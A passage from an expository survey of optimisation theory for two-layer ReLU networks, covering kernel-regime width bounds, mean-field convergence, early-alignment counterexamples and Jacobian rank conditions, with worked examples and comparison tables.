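As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ0/2, the sum of squared errors falls at least as fast as e^(−λ0t). Equivalently, the squared gradient norm is at least λ0 times the loss, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. That condition fails near the global minima of slightly overparameterised students in the teacher–student setting, but here it only has to hold along the training path.

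Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that an infinitely wide network with smooth neurons trains like a linear model with a fixed kernel, or measure of similarity between inputs. They called this kernel the neural tangent kernel. The matrix H∞ contains its values on the training set for a network whose first layer is trained. The term "kernel regime" comes from this connection.

### Why H hardly changes

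The difficulty is that the reasoning is circular. The errors shrink exponentially if H stays close to its starting value, and H stays close if the weights move little, but the only reason to expect the weights to move little is that the errors shrink exponentially.

Du and colleagues first bound the movement, assuming that the errors do shrink. Each output weight has size 1/√m, so a neuron moves at a speed of at most 1/√m times the sum of the absolute errors. Integrating over all of training, the total distance is at most

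2√n ‖e(0)‖ / (λ0√m),

where ‖e(0)‖ is the square root of the initial sum of squared errors. (The published lemma omits the factor of 2, which only affects a constant in the final width.) The initial errors are typically of constant size, so ‖e(0)‖ is about √n and the distance is of order n/(λ0√m). In a wider network more neurons share the work, and each of them needs to move less.

The proof next bounds how many signs can flip if every neuron stays within a distance R of its start. A neuron can change its activity on an input x only if its initial dot product w·x lies between −R and R. That dot product is a standard Gaussian, so the probability is at most about 0.8R, and the expected change in any entry of H is at most about 1.6R. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the changes in all n² entries add up to at most 1.6n²R/δ with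 probability at least 1 − δ. Taking R as a small constant times δλ0/n² keeps this total below λ0/4, so H stays well conditioned.

A proof by contradiction avoids the circularity. Suppose the network is wide enough that the bound on movement is smaller than R, but some neuron still reaches distance R from its starting point. Until the first time this happens, H is well conditioned and the errors shrink exponentially, so the bound applies and the neuron has moved less than R. This is a contradiction, so no neuron ever reaches distance R.

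The bound on movement falls below R when the width is at least a constant times

n⁶ / (λ0⁴δ³).

With this width, gradient flow drives the loss to zero at the exponential rate above with probability at least 1 − δ. The same width works for gradient descent with step size η of order λ0/n², and each step multiplies the sum of squared errors by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. A finite step can carry a neuron across a boundary, so the proof separates the neurons that could cross and treats their effect as a small disturbance. Training both layers adds only a logarithmic factor to the width.

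### What the extra width buys

For orthonormal inputs, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, H∞ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so λ0 = 1/2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the required width is

10¹⁸ × 16 × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10²⁵,

multiplied by an unspecified constant. On the same data, 41 neurons are enough for a 99% chance that the starting basin contains a global minimum.

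Hardly any of this extra width is needed at initialisation. Du and colleagues need a width of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ), about 5 × 10⁷ here, to make the initial H close enough to H∞. The rest ensures that sign flips during training do not change H too much. With the full width, the theorem establishes where gradient descent ends and how fast it gets there, which the starting basin alone does not determine. It also covers training sets with far more examples than dimensions, provided that no two inputs are parallel.

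Much of the required width is an artefact of the proof method, though. The proof adds up possible changes in all n² entries of H, but when the inputs are perpendicular, all but the n diagonal entries are always zero. The proof also uses Markov's inequality, so requiring a failure probability of 1% multiplies the width by a million.

### Descent still leaves the starting cell

The theorem does not show that a very wide network trains inside its starting cell. Li and Liang observed that most signs stay the same, but a single flip is enough to put the weights in another cell. The share of signs that can flip is at most about 0.8R, and the distance a neuron moves is of order 1/√m, so the bound on the share shrinks as the network widens. But there are mn signs in total, so the bound on the number of flips grows like √m. In the orthonormal example, the share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still allows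 about 10¹⁹ flips.

More width would not fix this, because the smallest of mn random dot products in absolute value is typically of order 1/(mn), which shrinks much faster than the order-1/√m bound on how far a neuron moves. The proof works because H is nearly the same in all the cells along the path, and it does not use the starting cell's basin value.

Experiments show the same pattern at ordinary widths. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions and found that a smaller share of signs flipped in wider networks. Razborov (2022) counted the flips in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*. The table gives averages over ten runs with 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, random labels and a fixed output layer. The last column is the distance moved by the vector of all first-layer weights, divided by √(md), the vector's approximate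 initial length.

| Width m | Signs that flipped at least once | Share of all signs | Distance moved, relative to starting length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,255 | 23.3% | 79% |
| 200 | 34,320 | 17.2% | 53% |
| 500 | 55,638 | 11.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 76,410 | 7.6% | 22% |

Making the network ten times as wide multiplied the number of flips by 3.3, close to the factor of √10 expected from the bound. All these runs fitted the labels. Even with only 100 examples and 100 neurons, the smallest number of flips in any run was 657, so all these networks left their starting cells.

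### Bringing the width down

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of the proof and improved the probability estimates. Because the neurons are initialised independently, large deviations in their average are far less likely than Markov's inequality allows. This reduces the required width to order n⁴/λ0⁴ and makes its dependence on δ logarithmic. The exponent of n falls to 2 if the inputs are also nearly perpendicular and the contribution of a single random neuron to H always stays close to its average. For 1,000 orthonormal inputs, which meet both conditions, the required width is about 4 × 10⁶ before constants and logarithms.

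Another way to reduce the required width is to assume random inputs. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere, with n between d and a multiple of d². They show that a width of order n⁴/d³ is enough, which is about a million neurons for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the width falls to order n²/d, or about 10,000 neurons. Smooth activations are easier because a small change in the weights always causes a small change in the derivative, while the derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Razborov later reduced the ReLU width for random inputs to the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, which is also about 10,000 in this example.

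Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proves convergence without counting sign flips. When both layers train, the output weights alone can reduce the loss as long as Z, the table of hidden-neuron outputs, keeps rank n by some margin. Since max(0, z) never changes faster than z, a small change in the weights changes Z only slightly, whether or not any signs flip. For suitable random data and LeCun's initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs its neuron receives, the required width is of order n². Razborov's more careful calculation gives the larger of n² and nd.

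This applies the random-layer argument of Livni and colleagues to ordinary training. Nguyen also proves that a width of n can be enough for gradient descent to succeed, as well as for a perfect fit to exist. The proof uses an unusual initialisation, in which the output weights are all zero and the first-layer weights are large enough to give Z rank n by a wide margin.

### Starting the neurons in pairs

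Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, lowered the width needed for the proof to order n²/λ0² for arbitrary non-parallel inputs by initialising neurons in pairs. The two neurons in each pair start with identical weight vectors and have output weights 1 and −1, so they cancel and the network initially predicts exactly zero on every example.

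Pairing makes it possible to drop the factor 1/√m from the output weights. It keeps the initial error to the size of the labels, whereas without pairing the initial predictions would be of order √m and correcting them would take more movement. Dropping the factor also gives each neuron a much stronger effect on the predictions, so it needs to move only a distance of order n/(λ0m), compared with n/(λ0√m) in the earlier proof. Its distance from the boundaries is the same as before, so fewer signs flip and a narrower network is enough.

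Pairing also slightly improves the odds of a good starting basin. If a pair is active on an example, one of its two neurons has the output sign the label requires, so a pair covers a given example with probability 1/2. For 1,000 linearly independent inputs, the union bound guarantees a 99% chance of a good basin with 17 pairs, or 34 neurons, compared with 41 without pairing.

### Classification with a margin

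When the labels are 1 and −1, a network can bring the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yN(x))), close to zero by getting the sign of each prediction right and then increasing the prediction's size. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) used this in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* to prove a bound on the required width in which the number of examples appears only inside a logarithm.

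A margin γ replaces λ0 as the measure of how difficult the data is. It is defined by assigning each possible initial weight vector a change of length at most 1. The change raises or lowers the prediction on each example that activates the neuron, and has no effect on the others. This effect is averaged over random neurons and counted as positive if it moves the prediction towards the label. The data has margin γ if some assignment of changes makes this average at least γ on every example. Ji and Telgarsky show that a positive γ exists whenever no two inputs are parallel.

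If ε is the target for the average loss during training, their theorem requires a width of

65,536 × (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸,

and guarantees success with probability at least 1 − 3δ. For a fixed margin and δ = ε = 0.01, going from a thousand examples to a million increases this by only about 23%.

The margin usually depends on n, however. For orthonormal inputs, the best margin is about 1/√(2n) whatever the labels are, because each push must be shared among about half of the examples. With n = 1,000, the margin is 0.022 and the width comes to about 10²⁰. Ji and Telgarsky point out that γ can be as small as order 1/√n for random labels. It can be much larger when the labels follow a simple rule. In one of their examples, the label depends on only two coordinates of the input and γ is at least of order 1/ln n.

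By pairing neurons, Munteanu and colleagues reduce the required width's dependence on the margin γ from 1/γ⁸ to 1/γ². For orthonormal inputs, this lowers the width from order n⁴ to order n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column applies each bound to 1,000 orthonormal inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with δ = 0.01. The figure for Oymak and Soltanolkotabi comes from their general condition, which does not assume random inputs.

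| Result | Loss | Layers trained | Assumptions | Width | Orthonormal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liang, 2018 | cross-entropy | first | structured data | polynomial in n and 1/ε | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | squared | first or both | no parallel inputs | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Song and Yang, 2019 | squared | first | no parallel inputs | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | squared | first | random inputs, d ≤ n ≤ cd² | n⁴/d³ | 10³ |
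| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019 | logistic | first | margin γ | 1/γ⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Nguyen, 2021 | squared | both | random inputs | n² or nd | 9 × 10⁶ |
| Munteanu and colleagues, 2022 | squared | first | no parallel inputs, paired start | n²/λ0² | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Munteanu and colleagues, 2022 | logistic | first | margin γ, paired start | 1/γ² | 2 × 10³ |
| Razborov, 2022 | squared | first or both | random inputs | n or n⁴/d⁴ | – |

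For squared loss and arbitrary non-parallel inputs, the smallest width in the table is n²/λ0². More recent work on the kernel regime has mostly turned to other questions. For instance, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improves the guarantees for new examples and for deep networks, but still requires a width that contains the factor 1/γ⁸.

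Song and Yang list as open problems whether a width proportional to n is enough, and whether even the number of first-layer weights, md, need only be proportional to n. In two dimensions these are the same question, and Munteanu and colleagues show that a width growing more slowly than n is not enough there. They space n points evenly around a circle and alternate the labels. Along a closed path through these points, the network's output is made of straight pieces, and each neuron adds at most two bends. To follow the labels, the output needs a bend among every three consecutive points, so the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to n.

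On the same data, a proof that relies on the kernel needs slightly more neurons, at least order n log n. If no neuron's boundary passes between any of four consecutive points, the linear model around the start gets at least one of them wrong. A random neuron separates a given group of four with probability of order 1/n, and there are n/4 groups. Separating every group is therefore a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which collecting all n different coupons takes about n log n random draws.

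The missing constants can be very large. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a version of the kernel-regime proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version covers smooth, bounded neurons such as tanh and excludes ReLU, but it has the same structure and all its constants are explicit. The theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 random examples in eight dimensions, and up to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 examples in 16 dimensions. Here too, nearly all of the width is needed to control training after initialisation, since the condition on the initial kernel alone requires between 2 × 10⁸ and 9 × 10⁸ neurons.

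### The lazy-training objection

In the kernel regime, a network fits its labels while its neurons barely move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this "lazy training" and doubted that it explains the success of neural networks in practice. In the orthonormal example with Du and colleagues' width, a neuron's weight vector starts with a length of about 32 and moves by less than 10⁻⁹. Each neuron therefore still responds to almost exactly the same inputs, and the network is in effect a linear model built on random features. It does not learn useful features, whereas student neurons in the teacher–student setting do when they turn towards the teacher's neurons.

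The objection limits what the theorems explain but does not affect the theorems themselves, which are about fitting the training set. Like the random-layer argument, the bounds for squared loss hold even when the labels are pure noise, so they do not guarantee accuracy on new examples. Ji and Telgarsky partially answer this for classification. Their margin γ is larger when the labels follow a simple rule, and they prove that on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples are enough for an error rate of ε on new ones. Lazy training can therefore generalise, but only to the extent that the fixed kernel separates the classes.

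Razborov considers the criticism "not entirely unfounded" but defends the work because, for regression, the evidence of convergence outside the kernel regime was at best fragmentary or empirical in 2022, and because mathematicians usually approach a hard problem by developing tools on simpler cases.

Razborov's own experiments suggest that the tools should work beyond the cases already proved. With 100 neurons in 100 dimensions, which makes 10,000 first-layer weights, gradient descent fitted up to 5,000 random examples. In the single run with 5,000, the smallest eigenvalue of H was still 36% of its initial value, even though about 42% of the signs flipped. None of the squared-loss theorems in the table covers a network with so many more examples than neurons.

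When Razborov chose the labels so that the whole initial error fell on one example, the same network converged in 19 of 20 runs with 1,000 examples but in none of 10 runs with 2,000. Proofs outside the kernel regime have since appeared for squared loss on more favourable data. One, by Dana and colleagues, requires only about log n neurons when d is at least a constant times n².

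## 2018–2026: infinite width, and wide networks that get stuck when started near zero

In the kernel regime, the neurons of a very wide network barely move during training. In the mean-field limit, they keep moving and learning at any width, and the network becomes a distribution over neurons. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if training starts from a sufficiently spread-out distribution and converges, it converges to a global minimum. This guarantee does not cover ordinary ReLU networks trained on finitely many examples. On some small training sets, these networks get stuck at any width if their weights start close enough to zero.

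### Training as a moving distribution

The mean-field limit divides the network's output by its width,

N(x) = (1/m) × [v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘ·x)],

and speeds up training by the same factor, so a neuron's speed does not depend on the width. Each prediction is now an average over the neurons and depends only on how they are distributed. The loss is convex in this distribution, because mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their predictions. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee success, though, since training can only move neurons continuously and cannot replace one distribution with another.

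Let the loss be half the average squared error, and let eₜ be the label minus the prediction on example t. Each neuron then moves in the direction that most increases

G(w, v) = (1/n) × the sum over t of eₜ v max(0, w·xₜ),

which measures how well the neuron's output matches the current errors. If G is positive for some possible neuron, adding a little of that neuron lowers the loss. At a global minimum, G is therefore zero for every possible neuron. At other stationary points, G is flat at the neurons that are present but positive somewhere else.

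Doubling w and v multiplies G by four, so ‖w‖² + v² grows at rate 4G. Suppose training converged to a network that fits the input (1, 0) with label 1 but predicts 0 on the input (0, 1) with label −1. The errors are 0 and −1, so G is positive for any neuron that has a negative output weight and is active on (0, 1). If such a neuron has second weight a and output weight −a, then a grows like e^(t/2). A group of these neurons, however small at first, would eventually change the predictions, so training cannot have converged to this network.

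In the terminology of the 2016 width bounds, a neuron like this "covers" the second example. Those bounds depend on the number of covering neurons at the start of training, but the mean-field argument holds only if some remain near the end.

### The assumptions

Chizat and Bach require the initial neurons to surround the origin, so that any continuous path from a small sphere to a larger one meets the distribution. No finite network satisfies this. If neurons move smoothly, training preserves the property, because a continuous deformation cannot open a hole in the distribution. The theorem also assumes that:

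- the loss is convex and smooth in the predictions;
- a neuron's output has a derivative that varies smoothly with its weights;
- G is not pathological, in a technical sense related to Sard's theorem;
- the distribution of neurons converges as training continues.

ReLU violates the second condition because of its kink. Chizat and Bach therefore fix the output signs and replace each first-layer weight θ with θ|θ|. They state the result for any input distribution with finite second moments, but this change does not remove every kink. For example, on the input (1, −1), the output max(0, θ₁|θ₁| − θ₂|θ₂|) still has a kink at θ = (1, 1). The condition therefore fails for a finite dataset that includes this input.

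Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, proved a version for ordinary ReLU neurons by assuming a smooth data distribution instead. Under this assumption, a small turn of a neuron's boundary changes its activity on only a proportionally small share of the inputs. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, but a finite training set does not, because an arbitrarily small turn can move a whole example across the boundary.

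This version shows that the loss approaches its lowest possible value if and only if G converges, without assuming that the distribution of neurons converges. If G converged to a nonzero limit, the average squared size of the neurons would grow exponentially, but the total drop in the loss limits that growth to slower than linear. Wojtowytsch could not show that G always converges, and described this as one of the most relevant open questions in theoretical machine learning. The proof also relies on a Sard-type condition that is known to hold in two dimensions but may fail in eight or more.

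### Further activations, and no usable width

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extended the argument to smooth activations such as GELU, SiLU and tanh, and to a single softmax attention layer with many heads. Most of these activations lack ReLU's exact scaling property, so the proof constructs an "escape region" around each non-optimal limit. Neurons that enter this region stay there and their output weights grow without bound, which rules out convergence to that limit. The results still assume that the distribution converges and that G satisfies conditions that are hard to check. One result for GELU and SiLU requires the inputs to have a probability density, which excludes finite training sets, while another allows such sets under a different condition on G.

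None of these theorems gives a usable width. Petit and colleagues prove that for every ε there is some width m₀ beyond which gradient flow ends within ε of the lowest possible loss, but they give no formula for m₀. Wojtowytsch calls the theory "purely qualitative". In one of Chizat and Bach's experiments, four ReLU neurons generated the labels from two-dimensional inputs. Networks of 10 and 100 neurons fit these labels, but a network of 5 did not.

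Infinite width doesn't make training fast either. Wojtowytsch notes that for general target functions, the squared error over the whole input distribution cannot fall faster than 1/t^(4/(d−2)), where t is the training time and d is the input dimension. At this rate, halving the error multiplies the training time by four in ten dimensions and by about 24 million in 100.

### Neurons turn before they grow

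Boursier and Flammarion studied training that starts with all weights near zero. Each neuron's output weight v starts with magnitude of order λ/√m, and its input weight vector w starts with ‖w‖ ≤ |v|. The factor 1/√m gives the mean-field scaling, and λ sets the overall scale. Gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant for each neuron, so with this initialisation the output weights never change sign.

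The initial predictions are of order λ², so at first the errors are almost equal to the labels and the neurons hardly affect one another. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards

D(w) = (1/n) × the sum of yₜxₜ over the examples on which it is active,

and a neuron with a negative output weight turns away from it. The time this takes does not depend on λ. Growing from size λ to an ordinary size takes a time of order ln(1/λ), because growth is at most exponential. If λ is small enough, the neurons therefore settle into a few directions while they are still tiny.

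Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018, using heuristic arguments. Boursier and Flammarion proved a version with explicit bounds. With λ = 10⁻⁶, for instance, their bounds allow an output weight to grow by a factor of 1,000 during a phase long enough for alignment, and the weight is still very small at the end. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, says that extensions to ReLU networks with more than two layers seem to be "widely open".

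### Three examples that trap any width

Boursier and Flammarion's counterexample applies to a range of training sets, each with three examples with two-dimensional inputs. In the following case, the second input coordinate is always 1 and acts as a bias.

| Input | Label | Neuron with w = (1, 0.1), v = 1 | Neuron with w = (−2, −0.8), v = 1 | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
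| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0.9, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The two neurons together fit all three labels exactly. A random neuron has about a 5.8% chance of matching a given one of them in both activity and output sign. With 100 neurons, there is therefore at least a 99.5% chance that the starting cell has basin value 0.

A tiny neuron that has a positive output weight and points in the direction (−2, −0.8) is active only on the left example, so it turns towards that input. On the way it becomes active on the middle example and then on the right one. Once it is active on all three, D is (0, 0.7), and the neuron turns to point straight up. Every neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on at least one example ends up pointing this way. Those that start inactive on all three never move, and the neurons with negative output weights stay small.

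The aligned neurons then grow together. They are all active on every example, so their combined prediction is linear in the input, and training stops at the best linear fit, which predicts 0.7 everywhere with an average squared error of 0.18.

At that point the errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a negative output weight could correct the middle prediction, but it would make the outer ones worse by at least as much. The middle input is the average of the outer two, so a neuron's output on the middle input is never more than the average of its outputs on the outer two. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active on only one outer example would lower the loss. The starting cell almost certainly had neurons like this, but they have all since changed direction.

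Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens whenever λ is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width m, so the result holds even as m goes to infinity. If each output weight starts strictly larger than the length of its neuron's weight vector, the end point is a bad local minimum. If the two are equal, the end point can be a saddle point, because some neurons may shrink to exactly zero.

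### Why this does not contradict the infinite-width theorems

The infinite-width theorems rely on neurons continuing to cover every direction, which Boursier and Flammarion call omnidirectionality. In the three-example case, training destroys this property. Two neurons with positive output weights can start in almost the same direction, one barely active on the left example and the other barely inactive. The active one turns upwards and the inactive one stays where it is, so a gap opens between them.

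With a differentiable activation, or with ReLU and smoothly distributed inputs, neighbouring neurons move at nearly the same speed, and the neurons between them spread out to fill any gap. The difference between Wojtowytsch's theorem and the counterexample comes from combining ReLU's kink with a finite training set. The initial weights do not explain it, because the theorem requires v² ≤ ‖w‖² and the counterexample requires v² ≥ ‖w‖², so a start with v² = ‖w‖² satisfies both.

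The counterexample depends on the initialisation and the activation function. If the output weights start smaller than the weight vectors, some output weights change sign during alignment, and networks wide enough to cover all directions fit the three examples. Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small signal when a neuron is inactive, also lets a wide enough network fit them unless λ shrinks as the width grows. Boursier and Flammarion expect both changes to fail on more complicated data. In one of their experiments, a network whose output weights could change sign ended up equivalent to five neurons on data that required eight.

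### Too many examples to fit

The same mechanism can stop a network from fitting ordinary noisy data, not just the three specially constructed examples. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) considered labels that are a linear function of the input plus random noise. They proved that with at least order d³ log d examples and λ at most of order 1/d, gradient flow very probably ends near the ordinary least-squares fit and never fits the noise, however wide the network is.

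With many examples, D(w) is close to its average over the input distribution. Only two directions then attract neurons, one for each output sign, so the network behaves like two neurons. But when the inputs are orthogonal, there can be about 2ⁿ such directions, and early alignment need not prevent a perfect fit.

The theorem assumes that the input distribution is symmetric and has a gap around the plane where the true linear function is zero. The experiments used Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, without the gap, and networks of 10,000 neurons. These networks fitted small training sets perfectly, but not those of about 3,000 examples or more. The share of neurons that ended up closely aligned with the least-squares direction (absolute cosine above 0.9) rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000.

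With 3,000 examples, these networks still had more than three neurons per example. There was therefore a path from every starting point to a perfect fit along which the loss never rose, but training did not follow one.

On this data, failing to fit the training set improves predictions on new examples. The excess error of the least-squares fit shrinks in proportion to d/n, while the error of a network that fits the noise does not vanish. Boursier and Flammarion saw similar behaviour with a more complex target, with GELU neurons and with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They say early alignment may not be the only cause. Other researchers have argued that large step sizes make perfect fits unstable, but Boursier and Flammarion's networks failed to fit even with very small steps.

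### The same starting cell at two scales

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no signs, so the starting cell and its basin value stay the same, and Safran and Shamir's bounds hold for Gaussian weights of any scale. The scale can still affect the outcome of training. Without the factor 1/√m, a very wide network trains in the kernel regime and reaches a global minimum, but the same random directions and signs can lead to a bad minimum when λ is small.

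The three examples show this with only two neurons. We can rescale each neuron of the exact solution so that its output weight equals the length of its weight vector, without changing the predictions. If we then multiply all the weights by a number c slightly below 1, gradient flow returns to a perfect fit. But if c = 0.01, both neurons turn upwards before they grow, and training ends with an average squared error of 0.18.

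Both starts are in the same cell, on a straight line from the origin to a global minimum. Along this line, the average squared error is 0.67(1 − c²)², which falls to zero as c rises to 1. Gradient flow from the smaller start leaves the line because turning the neurons initially lowers the loss faster than growing them in their current directions.

This dependence on scale remains even when almost every cell contains a global minimum and no bad local minimum. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied the loss with weight decay in extremely wide networks, where this condition holds. They found that training from small weights can still converge to a bad local minimum, and concluded that such results about the shape of the loss are mainly relevant when the initial weights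 are large.

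## 2020–2024: how many sign patterns are good, and what a random sample of them can fit

The 2016 width bounds cover only four special kinds of data. Later work on sign patterns covers more ordinary data, but much of it is about whether a cell contains a bad local minimum, and a cell without one doesn't necessarily contain a good minimum. A 2020 convex reformulation of training and a 2024 analysis of it fill most of this gap.

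### A rank condition that rules out bad minima

In *No bad local minima*, Soudry and Carmon (2016) studied local minima strictly inside a cell. The squared loss is differentiable there, so its gradient is zero at any such minimum. Their argument uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each first-layer weight and a column for each example. Each entry is the rate at which the prediction for that example changes with that weight. In the column for example xₜ, each neuron i that is active on xₜ contributes the d entries of vᵢxₜ, and each inactive neuron contributes d zeros.

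The gradient with respect to the first layer is zero exactly when the Jacobian's columns, each multiplied by the error on its example, add up to zero. If the Jacobian has rank n, its columns are linearly independent, so the sum is zero only when every error is zero. Every stationary point in such a cell therefore fits the data perfectly.

For example, take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and two neurons that are active on all three. The third column is the sum of the first two, so errors of 1, 1 and −1 cancel and the gradient is zero. If the second neuron is inactive on (0, 1), the three columns are linearly independent, so the rank is 3 and the gradient is zero only when all three errors are zero.

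The Jacobian has md rows, so rank n requires md ≥ n. Soudry and Carmon proved that md ≥ n is also enough for almost every data set, but only for leaky ReLU networks with noise that multiplies each neuron's output on each example by a separate random number. In their experiments with ordinary ReLU and no noise, the training error fell to zero once md exceeded n.

The noise is a weak point because, as Soudry and Hoffer (2017) pointed out in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, extremely small noise hardly changes the loss at a bad minimum. Such noise can therefore remove the minimum from the theorem's scope only by moving it to a cell boundary or sending its weights to infinity.

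### Comparing volumes

Soudry and Hoffer removed the noise and compared the volumes of good and bad cells, where volume means the probability that random Gaussian weights fall in them. They assumed Gaussian inputs and an input dimension between roughly √n and n. A cell is bad here if it contains a differentiable local minimum that misclassifies more than a fixed share of the examples. As n grows, the total volume of the bad cells is at most about

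exp(−γn^(3/4)(md)^(1/4)),

where γ depends on that share. The reason is that the activity pattern in a bad cell must have low rank as a table of numbers, which is exponentially unlikely for a random start. The cells that contain a global minimum have a total volume of at least about exp(−2n ln n). The bad cells are therefore much rarer than the good ones if md exceeds n by a factor of more than order (ln n)⁴.

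This doesn't mean that a random start is likely to land in a good cell. For 1,000 examples, the lower bound on the volume of the good cells is about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem still holds if almost every random start lands in a cell that is neither good nor bad. Soudry and Hoffer also warn that gradient descent could reach a bad minimum in a tiny cell from an exponentially large region around it.

Their networks fit the data with far fewer neurons than the theorem needs for its guarantee. One with 16 neurons sorted 50,000 CIFAR images into two groups of classes without error, whereas n(ln n)⁴/d is about 220,000 neurons for those images. Another with 105 neurons sorted 1.28 million ImageNet images into two groups of classes with an error of 0.1%. In both cases md was about equal to n.

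### Counting good patterns

Karhadkar and colleagues counted cells without the noise or the Gaussian assumption. They showed that the output weights don't affect the rank of the Jacobian as long as none is zero, so for almost all inputs the rank depends only on which neurons are active on which examples. The entries of the matrix H in the kernel-regime proofs are dot products between the Jacobian's columns. Those proofs show that H's smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero throughout training, but full rank only requires it to be positive.

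The main theorem treats the activity pattern as a table of mn random bits. The proof splits the n examples into groups of at most m, and because md ≥ n, at most d groups are needed. By a known result on random matrices, the probability that the columns of random bits within a group are linearly dependent is at most a constant times 0.72ᵐ.

If the columns in every group are independent, the Jacobian has rank n when all examples in a group have the same input and each group's input lies along a different coordinate direction. The rank can fall below n only where certain polynomials in the inputs are all zero. At least one of these polynomials is nonzero for the inputs just described, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so the rank is n for almost all inputs.

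According to the theorem, for all but a fraction ε of these tables, every differentiable stationary point with nonzero output weights is a global minimum. The theorem requires the width to be at least the larger of n/d and order log(n/(εd)). The logarithmic condition contains an error, because the last step of the proof uses about n/d for the number of groups instead of about n/m. Correcting this gives order log(n/ε).

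The difference matters when d is close to n. The published condition then allows the same width for every n, but at a fixed width, almost every table for a large enough training set includes an example that activates no neuron and so has a zero column in the Jacobian. If the inputs are linearly independent and all the labels are positive, the cell of such a table contains bad local minima that fit every example that activates a neuron and predict zero on the rest.

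A more serious limitation is that the count includes tables that no weights can produce. In the earlier case of ten examples in three dimensions, only 92 of a neuron's 1,024 conceivable patterns occur. For a network of four neurons, the narrowest with md ≥ n, weights can therefore produce only 0.0065% of the tables. If 1% of all tables were exceptions, they could include every table that weights can produce. This problem disappears when n ≤ d and the inputs are linearly independent, because every pattern then occurs.

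### One-dimensional inputs

For one-dimensional inputs and neurons with biases, Karhadkar and colleagues could list the cells that actually occur. Each neuron is active on all the examples to one side of a threshold, so it has 2n possible patterns. The Jacobian has rank n if some neuron is active on every example and, between each pair of neighbouring examples, some neuron switches on or off.

These are n requirements, and a pattern chosen uniformly from the 2n meets any given one with probability at least 1/(2n). As in the coupon collector's problem, a width of

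2n ln(n/ε)

is enough to meet them all in all but a share ε of the cells. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this is about 23,000 neurons.

The same width is also enough to handle cell boundaries and zero output weights, which the rank condition on the first layer doesn't cover. In most cells, each example has a neuron that is active on it and on everything to its right, but on nothing to its left. The outputs of these neurons form a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, which has rank n everywhere in the cell, so changing the output weights can always lower a positive loss.

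The paper calls this overparameterisation "mild", but it amounts to 23 neurons per example, well above the one per example in the older arguments. A width of order n log n is still unavoidable for a typical cell. If no neuron switches between three neighbouring examples, every neuron responds linearly across them, and their three columns are linearly dependent. Munteanu and colleagues found the same limitation in the kernel regime.

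### From shares of cells to random starts

Karhadkar and colleagues also bound the probability that a random start has a Jacobian of rank n. In one dimension, they assume the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are at least φ apart, and that the weights and biases are drawn uniformly from the same interval. A width of (4/φ) ln(n/ε) then gives rank n with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, this is again about 23,000 neurons. If the two closest inputs were ten times closer together, this width would be ten times larger.

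In higher dimensions, they measure how differently random neurons treat the examples. Record a neuron's activity on each example as 0 or 1. The data have separation γ if every fixed nonzero combination of these n numbers is itself nonzero with probability at least γ. Perpendicular inputs have γ = 1/2. If two inputs are at an angle of θ degrees, γ is at most θ/180, because most neurons are active on both or neither. For Gaussian weights, the required width is

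(8/γ²) ln(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

For 1,000 perpendicular inputs and ε = 0.01, this is about 380 neurons. The exact requirement is much lower, because linearly independent inputs give rank n whenever every example activates at least one neuron. With 17 neurons, this happens at least 99% of the time.

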